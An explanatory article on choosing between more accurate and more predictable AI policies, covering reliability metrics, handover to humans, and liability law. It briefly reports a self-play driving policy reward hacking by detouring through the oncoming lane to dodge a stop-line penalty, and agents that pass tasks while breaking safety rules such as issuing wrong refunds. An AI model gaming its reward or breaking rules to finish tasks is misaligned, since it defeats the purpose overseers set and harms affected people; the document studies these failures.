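# Better Results or Predictable Behaviour: Choosing AI Policies When the Two Conflict, and Who Pays for Failures Nobody Foresaw

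## The choice between better results and predictable behaviour

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how good their results are on average and in how well people can predict where they will fail. Sometimes no available system is best on both counts, and whoever builds or buys one has to give up some of one advantage to get more of the other. The choice raises engineering and ethical questions, and when an unexpected failure injures someone, a court may have to decide who pays.

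Suppose a company runs driverless taxis. Its present driving system fails often at night and rarely by day. Its engineers have trained a successor that fails half as often overall, but nobody has found a pattern in its failures, which happen day and night, on empty and crowded roads. If both systems run around the clock and their failures are equally serious, the successor hurts fewer people. But the company could keep the old system for day trips and give the night trips to human drivers. It can't do the same with the successor, because it can't tell in advance which trips are dangerous. Whether the old system with human drivers at night does less harm than the successor depends on what share of the old system's failures happen at night and how safely the human drivers drive then.

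Automated vehicles on real roads also have weak hours like these. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares crashes by automated driving systems with crashes by people, cites a matched study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024). That study compared 2,100 accidents of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 accidents of human-driven ones, and found that accidents of the automated and assisted vehicles were 5.25 times more frequent at dawn or dusk. The review also cites Kusano and colleagues (2024), who found that Waymo's driverless cars had an 80% lower rate of injury crashes than human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles. The two figures can't be combined because the fleets differ. They also measure different things, since an average over all driving does not show the conditions in which a system is weak.

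### Policies, and methods nobody planned

A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses what to do in each situation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, π(s), which assign one action to each situation s, from stochastic policies, π(a | s), which assign a probability to each action a in that situation. Under a stochastic policy, a self-driving car might brake on one occasion and swerve on the next in identical circumstances. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, which developers train instead of writing the rule themselves.

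In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The reward defines success but leaves the method open. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies in a simulator where copies of the same policy drove the other cars. They penalised crossing a stop line on a red light. The line spanned only the lane entering the intersection, and the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected were of this kind, and the rest came from a mismatch between the training and test simulators. They deliberately set no penalty for running stop signs because they treated those lines as yield lines, and the policy stopped at them only when another vehicle was approaching.

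Rewarding results alone can produce driving that works but that other road users wouldn't expect. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to arrive in reverse, or on the wrong side of the road. They therefore trained the policy to drive more like the people in 30 minutes of recorded driving. In tests among replayed human traffic, collisions that were the policy's own fault fell from 2.1% to 0.7% of runs, though runs in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. So more familiar behaviour sometimes improves results, which makes the overseer's choice easier.

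Developers also sometimes want a system to find methods they did not plan. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on reasoning problems by rewarding correct final answers and a fixed format. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model began to write longer answers, check its steps and try alternatives, though nobody had taught it to do so. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly worse performance. This trade-off was similar to the taxi company's, though its purpose was readability.

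An emergent failure occurs when an AI system does harm by a method that nobody programmed or intended, and that arose from its training or its interaction with the world.

### Who has to choose

The overseer is whoever decides whether to train a policy further, release it, buy it or keep it in use. This is often the developer. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who can fix failures found in testing, such as an agent deleting an important database, but who must eventually stop testing while other failures remain undiscovered.

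Regulators take up the decision after the cars are already on the road. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software performs in reduced visibility. It has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a required step before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026).

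Organisations that deploy AI, and the people who supervise it at work, are overseers too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) suggest that an organisation set minimum standards of consistency and safety before it moves an agent (an AI system that takes actions to carry out tasks) from a pilot into real use. They add that if an agent completes nine tasks in ten and its failures follow no predictable pattern, it can still be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its output, but it would be unacceptable working alone.

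These overseers do not know the same things. A developer has seen thousands of test runs, while a user has seen perhaps twenty outputs. The same failure can be familiar to the developer and surprising to the user, so anyone who claims that a policy is predictable needs to specify for whom.

### Four properties under one word

People call a policy predictable for at least four reasons, and a policy can have one of the properties without the others.

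An AI system may be predictable in the sense that it gives the same result on repeated runs, which engineers call consistency. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 language models through each task five times, with the adjustable randomness set to zero where the model allowed it, and found that agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another attempt. Consistency alone guarantees little, since a car that always misjudges one particular roundabout is consistent but still surprises everyone the first time.

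Overseers may also know what kinds of failure to expect, as NHTSA now does with poor visibility, but it is harder to predict which cases will fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, asks the narrower question of whether the system's own confidence can separate success from failure. A person or a separate program can also make the prediction, and for the old taxi the time of day was enough to go on.

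Finally, behaviour may stay stable when conditions change, which engineers call robustness. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that people often want outputs they could not have produced themselves, so they need to anticipate whether an output will be good and safe, not exactly what it will be. Its example is six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, another as fog thickens, and two fail in patterns that no simple rule captures. Because the averages are equal, the preference for the systems with simple patterns is easy to accept. The paper also puts predictability ahead of performance, a stronger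 claim that an example with equal averages cannot support. Rabanser and colleagues likewise prefer expected failures to rare but unpredictable ones, citing practice in aviation and nuclear power.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives a reason that might support choosing predictable behaviour, which is that predictable failures are manageable. That holds only where somebody can manage them. If a taxi company knows that its AI drives badly in the dark, but has no night drivers and will not suspend its service, knowing this will not prevent accidents.

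### What users mean by it

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked 20 online workers what it means to understand an AI system, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. They asked another 20 to describe what it is like to feel able to predict one. From the answers and the theory of uncertainty, they identified three aspects of predictability. Epistemic predictability depends on whether the user has seen enough of the system's behaviour. Aleatory predictability depends on how little randomness the system contains. More observation doesn't improve it, just as someone who knows everything about a die still cannot predict the roll. Effective predictability is whether the user can tell, overall, what the system will do. Not everyone wanted as much predictability as possible, and one participant thought AI should be "just unpredictable enough and in the right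 way".

The researchers built a six-item questionnaire on these aspects and tested it on 200 people. Scores for the three aspects correlated at around 0.9, so users hardly distinguished them in their ratings, even though they could tell them apart in conversation.

A second experiment, also with 200 people, compared how predictable a program felt with how well people could predict it. Participants saw 20 examples of a simple program labelling restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and then guessed its labels for new sentences. For some participants, the researchers had added random noise to the program's word scores, which made the guesses markedly worse but did not make the program feel less predictable. Participants who saw the labels explained with heat maps found the program more predictable than those who saw bar charts, but guessed no better. The unadjusted correlation between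 felt predictability and correct guesses was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, although a model that adjusted for trust and other factors found a moderate link. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of the reviews and mistook it for knowledge of the program.

The program only added up word scores, and nothing was at stake, so the effects may be larger or smaller with a language model or a self-driving car. Still, an overseer's feeling that they can predict a policy is weak evidence that they can, and they should test their predictions on cases the policy has not yet handled.

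### Predictable in kind, predictable in the instance

The legal questions depend mostly on whether a failure is predictable in kind or in the instance. A failure is predictable in kind when people know that failures of that sort will occur, but not when. It is predictable in the instance when they can say beforehand which particular cases will go wrong. After enough testing, the taxi company knows how often the successor will hit something, but not on which trip. It can't predict the trip for the old system either, but it knows the hours when that system will fail, which is enough to arrange a handover.

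Whether a failure was predictable in kind depends on how broadly the kind is described. Engineers have long known that a system may earn its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, which they call reward hacking. When the car avoided the red light by driving through the oncoming lane, the failure was predictable as a case of reward hacking, but the Tartu researchers found the specific detour round the end of the stop line by reviewing the violations afterwards. Li and colleagues let the developer decide what counts as a new kind of failure. One practical criterion they suggest is to count a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have dealt with it. This suits someone deciding whether to go on testing, but a court deciding whether an injured person should be paid has a different purpose and may draw the line elsewhere.

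### The law in outline

Tort law is the part of civil law that decides when a person who suffers harm can make someone else pay for it, even without a contract between them. It both compensates victims and deters harm. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) stresses deterrence, in which the prospect of paying damages pushes producers to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

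To establish negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the injury. Harm is legally foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated harm of that kind, so defendants are not excused merely because they never thought of the danger. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes a stricter standard for AI than reasonable care usually sets, based on whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm.

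Strict liability applies even without proof of carelessness. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock pays for the injuries that follow, however careful they were. The claimant still has to prove the injury and its cause.

Product liability covers harm from defective products and borrows from both negligence and strict liability. A defect is, roughly, a flaw that makes a product less safe than the law requires. When a single unit departs from its design, like a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack, American courts apply strict liability. A design defect is in the design itself, so every unit shares it. Most American courts then weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which is close to a negligence test. A producer may also be liable for failing to warn of a risk that users would not notice. A learned policy is identical in every car that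 carries it, so complaints about it will mostly concern design. American courts have not consistently answered whether software is a "product" at all. Sharkey argues that AI should count as one because it can do harm on a massive scale.

Liability law is relevant here because it has long had to decide who pays when a useful product causes unexpected harm. Sharkey traces how the American rules developed in response to such products. After the motor car arrived, courts let injured people sue a manufacturer they had never dealt with. Mass production led to strict liability for defective goods, and the law of design defects developed because complex products could hurt people even when made exactly to plan. Medicines are perhaps the closest parallel to AI, since trials before approval never reveal every danger, and new ones appear once a larger and more varied population takes the drug.

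Courts, however, consider one past injury, whereas an overseer considers all the injuries a policy might cause, so they can reach different conclusions. A passenger injured by the old taxi at night has a strong claim in negligence, because the company knew the car had trouble in the dark and sent it out anyway. The successor injures fewer people, but a passenger it injures at noon may struggle to name anything the company should have done differently. That passenger's claim then depends largely on whether the law requires the company to have foreseen collisions in general or a collision more like this one.

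## How predictability is measured, and whether it rises with performance

Engineers measure predictability either by running a policy several times on the same task and seeing whether the results agree, or by forecasting whether it will succeed in each case and then checking the forecasts.

### Repeating the same task

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by repeating each task. If p is the share of runs on a task that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, because the score depends on whether the runs agree, not on whether the results are good. Three successes in five runs give (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04.

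Two agents with an accuracy of 60% can therefore have very different consistency scores. An agent that always solves the same six tasks out of ten scores 1, and an overseer can assign it only those six. An agent that solves every task on three runs out of five scores 0.04, and choosing which tasks to assign it would not help. With only five runs, though, luck can inflate the score. If an agent's success on every task were a coin toss, its true consistency would be 0, but five runs would give it 0.2 on average, because on some tasks it would succeed or fail nearly every time by chance.

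### Forecasting case by case

The other measures need a forecast for each case. In the taxi company example, now with invented and unrealistically bad numbers, the old system completes 9 of 10 day trips and 5 of 10 night trips without a failure. The successor completes 17 of 20 trips, with no pattern in its failures. Using earlier records, the company forecasts that the old system has a 0.9 chance of success by day and 0.5 at night. Its best forecast for the successor is 0.85 for every trip.

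Calibration is the match between forecast probabilities and actual success rates. To calculate it, put cases with similar forecasts into groups, find the gap between forecast and success rate in each group, and average the gaps by group size. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the result from 1, so that 1 is perfect:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) · |y_b − c_b|

Here group b contains n_b of the N cases, y_b is its success rate and c_b is its average forecast. Both taxi forecasts have a calibration of 1. If the company had also forecast 0.9 for the old system's night trips, all 20 trips would have had a forecast of 0.9 and a success rate of 0.7, so calibration would have been 0.8.

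The successor's forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing trips. That requires discrimination, the ability to give successes higher forecasts than failures. It can be measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The old system's 14 successes and 6 failures make 84 pairs. In 45 of them the success came by day and the failure at night, so the forecasts rank them correctly. Another 34 are ties and 5 are ranked incorrectly, so the AUROC is (45 + 17) / 84 = 0.74. For the successor every pair is a tie, which gives 0.5.

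Forecasts can also separate more likely outcomes from less likely ones without being calibrated. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' probabilities for individual cases were typically poorly calibrated. In many tasks, those probabilities still helped in deciding when to abstain, because the models were more accurate when the probabilities were more extreme.

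The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared gap between forecast and result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (forecast − result)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0. The old system's nine successful day trips contribute 0.01 each, its one failed day trip 0.81, and its ten night trips 0.25 each, for an average of 3.4 / 20 = 0.17. The successor gets a better score, 0.13, only because it fails less often, even though nobody can predict which of its trips will fail.

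*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds Winkler's score, which allows comparison between systems with different success rates. For each case, it takes the squared error of always forecasting c, the system's average success rate, and subtracts the squared error of the actual forecast. It divides the difference by (1 − c)² if the forecast was above c and by c² otherwise, then averages over all cases. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always forecasts c scores 0. The old system scores 0.26 and the successor 0.

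### Accepting some cases and refusing others

An overseer usually wants to know how much work a policy can safely take on. The accuracy-rejection curve shows this by plotting accuracy on the remaining cases against the share refused, when the cases with the lowest forecasts are refused first. The old system starts at 70% accuracy and reaches 90% once the company refuses all night trips. Refusing trips at random would leave the successor's accuracy at about 85%.

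The predictably valid region is the largest share of cases that the overseer can accept while errors among them stay within a set limit:

region(ε) = the largest share of cases with forecast ≥ t, over all thresholds t that keep errors at or below ε

The successor can take every trip if the limit is 20%, but none if it is 10%. The old system can take only the day trips under either limit.

| Measure | Old system | Successor | Perfect score |
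|---|---|---|---|
| Trips without a failure | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Calibration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Winkler's score | 0.26 | 0 | 1 |
| Predictably valid region, 20% limit | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Predictably valid region, 10% limit | 50% | 0% | 100% |

### Outside predictors: PredictaBoard

PredictaBoard applies these measures to language models. Each entry pairs a model with an assessor, a separate program that predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly. Pacchiardi and colleagues define unpredictability as the smallest expected forecasting error that any predictor from a given family can achieve with given resources. So a model that is unpredictable to a program with few resources may be predictable to a better one.

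The data are the right and wrong answers of 41 models to 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Each assessor converts the text of a question into numbers by one of four methods, then uses one of three simple classifiers, trained on a model's successes and failures, to forecast whether that model will answer correctly. It makes the forecast from the question alone, before the model has seen it. Combining the four methods with the three classifiers gives 12 assessors for each model, or 492 pairs of model and assessor.

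Most assessors did little better than chance, and some did worse. Only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7 or a Winkler's score of 0.15. The most accurate model got 75% of the questions right, so the best pairs had fairly large predictably valid regions at an error limit of 20%. The regions shrank drastically at 10% and were close to zero at limits stricter than 5%. The ranking of pairs also changed with the limit, as it did for the taxis. In one comparison, the pair with the larger region at 20% had the smaller one at 10%.

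The forecasts got worse when Pacchiardi and colleagues tried the same assessors on 5,761 questions from a different test, BIG-Bench Hard, and different pairs performed best. They also looked at the largest errors of the best pair at the 20% limit. The questions the model failed after the assessor confidently predicted success were short, and many looked straightforward. The questions it got right after the assessor predicted failure were very long, and many concerned law or engineering.

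These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the assessors had no access to their internal activity. Later work suggests that better signals exist. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes simple predictors that read a model's internal activity before it starts to answer a mathematics or programming question. This activity carried information about the model's chance of success, and the questions that were hard for the model were often not those that people found hard. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that a model's ratings of the effort a task needed, or of its own ability, usually predicted failure better than its stated confidence. The best of these ratings raised the AUROC by about 8 to 10 percentage points on average. A poor score on PredictaBoard may therefore mean only that the assessor was weak.

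### Fifteen agents and their own confidence

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents using the agents' own confidence as the forecast. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Such errors also distort calibration, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

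Besides the five ordinary runs of each task, there were others with reworded instructions, failing tools or changed data formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated twelve metrics:

- four for consistency, covering results, kinds of action, order of actions and resources used
- three for robustness, one for each type of disturbance
- three for predictability, namely calibration, discrimination and the Brier score
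- two for safety, covering how often an agent broke a rule and how serious the violations were.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models, though agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stalled or declined on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, for most models, selecting the tasks where the agent was most confident worked no better than selecting tasks at random. Newer agents therefore estimate how often they fail more accurately, but they are not much better at indicating which tasks they will fail.

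Newer models also broke fewer rules, although wrong refunds and charges remained the most common violation. An agent can still break rules while producing a correct result. In ShellBench, a test of 12 models on simulated office tasks, about one in ten of the runs that met the correctness requirements (2,589 of 26,151) included a safety failure, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026).

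Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. This makes an agent harder to audit, though it may not matter to a customer who gets the right refund.

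Their overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score. As the taxi figures show, this score can rise just because failures become rarer, so the separate results for calibration and discrimination are more informative. The agents' ratings of themselves are also only one kind of forecast, and an outside predictor might have done better. The researchers chose self-ratings because people who use these models through ordinary interfaces can't see the models' internal activity.

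### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

All these scores depend on test cases, but an overseer also wants to know what a policy will do in untested conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer about this from past behaviour. They assume that the system has an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training conditions, and that the system always chooses the best decision according to that model. The observer sees the decisions and their results, but not the model. They call the system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

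The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure level. All of these patients do well on A, and half of them do well on B. The system then treats patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will it choose?

For the 40% who had that blood pressure level anyway, the observer knows how well each treatment works. These patients add 0.4 to A's overall success rate and 0.2 to B's, which gives A an advantage of 0.2. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure, and they could add anything from −0.6 to +0.6 to A's advantage. So the overall advantage of A, according to the system's internal model, lies somewhere between −0.4 and +0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the training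 data equally well. In one, A works for 80% of patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The observer can't tell which of them the system has, and so can't rule out either treatment.

In this simple case, the observer can rule out B only if

P_A(success, z) − P_B(success, z) > 1 − P(z)

where z is the blood-pressure level that the drug imposes and P(z) the share of training patients who already had it. In words, the known advantage must exceed the share of patients whose response is unknown. Here 0.2 is less than 0.6. If 90% of patients had already had that level and the known advantage were still 0.2, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, and the observer could be sure that the system would choose A.

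If the observer knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the range runs from −1 to +1, so past behaviour rules out nothing. Data on the new patients can narrow the range, as can observing the system in several environments or knowing more about what causes what. Looser assumptions widen it. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the internal model to be slightly wrong about the training conditions, the range in the example grew to between −0.55 and +0.88.

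The bounds allow for every internal model that fits the data, however strange, so an overseer with good reason to rule some out can predict more. They also apply only to an overseer who observes behaviour from outside. But the system in the example had learned the exact effect of every treatment in training, and its choice was still unpredictable once conditions changed.

### Whether performance and predictability conflict

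A 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou and colleagues is titled "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable." Pacchiardi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, cite it as finding that success on difficult questions did not guarantee success on easy ones in the same subject, and that people's predictions became unreliable as the systems grew more capable.

Newer models still fail on easy questions, though the best do so rarely. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, grouped in families of four close variants. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they got all four right in only 85.8% of families on average. Some drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time, independently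 on each attempt, would get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest four-out-of-four score, 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

These five models got at least one answer right in every family, so an overseer could not have picked out a family they always failed and withheld it. The kind of failure was more predictable, since 73% of the wrong answers in the test came from errors in visual perception. Among 12 representative models, the share of families with at least one success varied only from 98.5% to 100%, while the share with four successes out of four ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Whether a model could do a task at all was therefore a poor guide to how dependably it would do it.

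Other results suggest that performance and predictability rise together. In PredictaBoard, the assessors with the highest AUROC were always paired with accurate models, and the best pairs at each error limit all included a model from the top quarter for accuracy. For the weakest models, no assessor beat a constant forecast on Winkler's score. This may be because a model that is mostly guessing leaves little pattern to find. Among the more accurate models, however, higher accuracy went with a somewhat lower AUROC. *SO-Arena* (2026), which defines reliability differently, also found only a loose link between reliability and performance. The two most reliable of its 18 models ranked sixth and eighth for performance.

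Predictors can look better than they are when they are tested on easy material. If failures are rare, a predictor that always forecasts success will usually be right, but it will never identify a failure. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small exploratory study, language models bet on whether other models would answer correctly. They were extremely good at predicting strong models that got nearly everything right, but mediocre at predicting whether those models would solve the harder items.

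Moving from a poor policy to a competent one will often improve both performance and predictability, so better policies are not always less predictable. The two goals conflict when choosing between particular policies, usually good ones, and an overseer can find out whether they conflict only by measuring both on the same cases.

Unless their accuracy is perfect, equally accurate models can differ in whether anyone can identify the tasks they will fail. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make reliability redundant, since a policy that always succeeds is consistent, a forecast of certain success is always right, and there are no failures left to predict. But they argue that agents are still far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

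The objection applies only when a policy is close to perfect. Under the formula for outcome consistency, a policy with accuracy a has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 70% accuracy this minimum is only 0.16, so almost any degree of consistency is possible. It rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so high accuracy does guarantee consistent results on a narrow job that a policy almost always gets right.

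Better performance does not guarantee that anyone can predict where the remaining failures will occur, and rarer failures give a predictor less to learn from. In 1,000 test cases, a policy that fails 10% of the time produces 100 failures, which may be enough to reveal a pattern, while one that fails 0.1% of the time produces only one.

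## When the less accurate but more predictable policy does less harm

When a policy's failures cluster in cases that people can recognise, handing those cases to people prevents many failures for a little extra work, as when the taxi company uses human drivers at night. Scattered failures are harder to prevent because people would have to take over nearly every case to avoid most of them. A policy that fails more often can therefore do less harm if its failures cluster and the overseer has arranged a handover.

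### A worked example

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a year. Its current policy gets 400 wrong, including 360 of the 1,000 claims from self-employed people, whose income is hard to work out, and 40 of the other 9,000. A new policy gets 200 wrong, or 2% of each type of claim. Caseworkers who decide self-employed claims by hand get 5% of them wrong.

If the office keeps the old policy and gives the 1,000 self-employed claims to caseworkers, the policy makes 40 errors and the caseworkers make 50, for a total of 90. The new policy alone makes 200. If caseworkers take the same claims under the new policy, the total rises to 230, because they make 50 errors where the policy would have made 20.

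| Arrangement | Errors in 1,000 self-employed claims | Errors in 9,000 other claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy decides everything | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Old policy, caseworkers take self-employed claims | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| New policy decides everything | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| New policy, caseworkers take self-employed claims | 50 | 180 | 230 |
| Old policy, new policy takes self-employed claims | 20 | 40 | 60 |

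An accuracy-rejection curve would include only the old policy's 40 errors on the claims it keeps, but these totals also include errors made by whoever handles the other claims.

The last arrangement is the best of the five, and it needs no caseworkers. But the office still has to know where the old policy fails to tell which claims to send to the new one. It also has to test and maintain both systems, and a supplier may withdraw the old version. The comparisons below assume that the office has to choose one policy.

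### What would change the answer

If the office has no caseworkers to spare, the new policy is better because it would make 200 errors instead of 400. But it would raise errors on the other 9,000 claims from 40 to 180, so the switch would leave some people worse off.

The caseworkers also have to be good enough. If they get a share h of the self-employed claims wrong, the old policy with handover does better as long as

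40 + 1,000 × h < 200

which means h must be below 16%. They don't need to match the new policy's 2%, because the old policy makes so few errors elsewhere. With caseworkers at 5%, the new policy overtakes the arrangement once its own errors fall below 90, a rate of 0.9%.

The office must also recognise self-employed claims in time. For every 100 it overlooks, the old policy makes 36 errors, where caseworkers would make 5. If the office overlooks more than about 35% of these claims, the old policy's advantage disappears. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this difficulty in theory. In its model, people decide what to delegate by sorting cases into categories, because they don't know every factor that matters in a particular case.

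The preference for the old policy rests on what people know about both policies now. Further testing could reverse it by revealing a pattern in the new policy's errors. To get below 90 errors with the same amount of human work, the office would need to identify 1,000 claims that contain more than 160 of the new policy's 200 errors.

### Counting the cost of people and the severity of harm

Suppose each claim that a caseworker decides costs the office an extra $30, or $30,000 for 1,000 claims. The old policy with handover makes 110 fewer errors than the new policy alone, so the office pays about $273 for each error it avoids. The new policy is the better choice if the average wrong decision does less than $273 of harm. A small overpayment that the office can easily recover might do less harm than that, but a family that loses its rent money suffers more.

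Errors also differ in severity, so a small number of remaining errors is reassuring only if someone has checked how harmful they are. Suppose the 40 errors that the old policy makes outside the self-employed group each do s times as much harm as any other error. The old arrangement then does 40s + 50 units of harm, against 200 for the new policy, and it loses its advantage once s exceeds 3.75.

To apply the same reasoning generally, an overseer can divide the cases into groups that people can recognise beforehand and ask of each group whether

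p × s > h × t + c

Here p is the policy's failure rate in the group, and s is the average harm of one of its failures. For a person handling the same cases, h is the failure rate and t is the average harm of a failure. The extra cost of having a person handle a case is c, measured in the same units as s and t. Where the inequality holds, the overseer should hand the group over to a person. The overseer then adds up the harm and cost of each policy, assuming the best handovers for that policy, and picks the policy with the lower total.

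If any wrong decision does $1,000 of harm, the expected harm of a self-employed claim under the old policy is $360. Having a caseworker decide it brings that down to $80 ($50 of expected harm and $30 of cost), so handing it over makes sense. Under the new policy the expected harm is only $20, so handing it over doesn't make sense. Harm and caseworker costs total $120,000 for the old policy with handover and $200,000 for the new policy alone.

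An average can hide a small chance of disaster, so an overseer may want to rule out some arrangements however well they score overall. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore add a limit on the probability of a specified severe event, or on the average harm in the worst cases.

### Handover in a test of clinical agents

Chatrath and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to AI agents that audit hospital records. An agent reads a patient's file, answers a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

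reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h

where c is now the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and a_h is the clinicians' success rate on the rest. For the benefits office the same formula gives 0.9 × 0.9956 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.991, which is 90 errors in 10,000.

They ran 16 systems on 750 cases, using half to choose each system's threshold and half to test it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. But showing statistically that the arrangement reached 76% reliability required clinicians to handle 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its successes from its failures better than GPT-5.4's did (AUROC 0.68 against 0.60). Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were practically unrelated.

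A less accurate system sometimes needed less clinician review. MiniMax-M3 was right on only 66.4% of cases, yet it met the reliability target with clinicians handling 33.9%, less than GPT-5.4 required. This comparison somewhat overstates MiniMax-M3's advantage. Systems that report only a few confidence levels allow only a few thresholds, so many of them overshot the target. Estimated reliability was 82.8% for GPT-5.4's arrangement and 80.9% for MiniMax-M3's, and part of GPT-5.4's extra review went towards that difference.

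The clinicians in this study were hypothetical. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that they would get 90% of the cases right, then calculated how far that figure could fall before each arrangement missed the target. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still meet the target with clinicians who were right 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4's needed 80.5%. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that such assumptions need their own evidence because a model's benchmark score does not show whether the people who review its work will catch its errors.

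### When users do the sorting

At the benefits office, a simple rule determines which claims go to caseworkers. In many other jobs, users decide case by case whether to rely on the AI, based on their experience with it. An update can make that experience misleading.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from Marvin and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead pay for a perfect check, which left them with no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. But its errors followed a rule, such as misjudging every blue square, which players could learn by playing.

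Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin now failed only on small blue squares, for example. This group did better than players who had no update. For another group, Marvin also began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. This group did worse than players who had no update, even though its AI was more accurate.

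The payoffs suggest how much the players' knowledge was worth. A player who knows the old rule and checks only the objects it covers earns 3.2 cents per object on average. Accepting everything from the improved Marvin earns 1 cent, and learning its new rule perfectly earns 3.4 cents. So the update is worth having for anyone who will use it long enough to learn the new rule. The harm comes while people still trust the AI in the wrong places, which in a hospital could mean injured patients.

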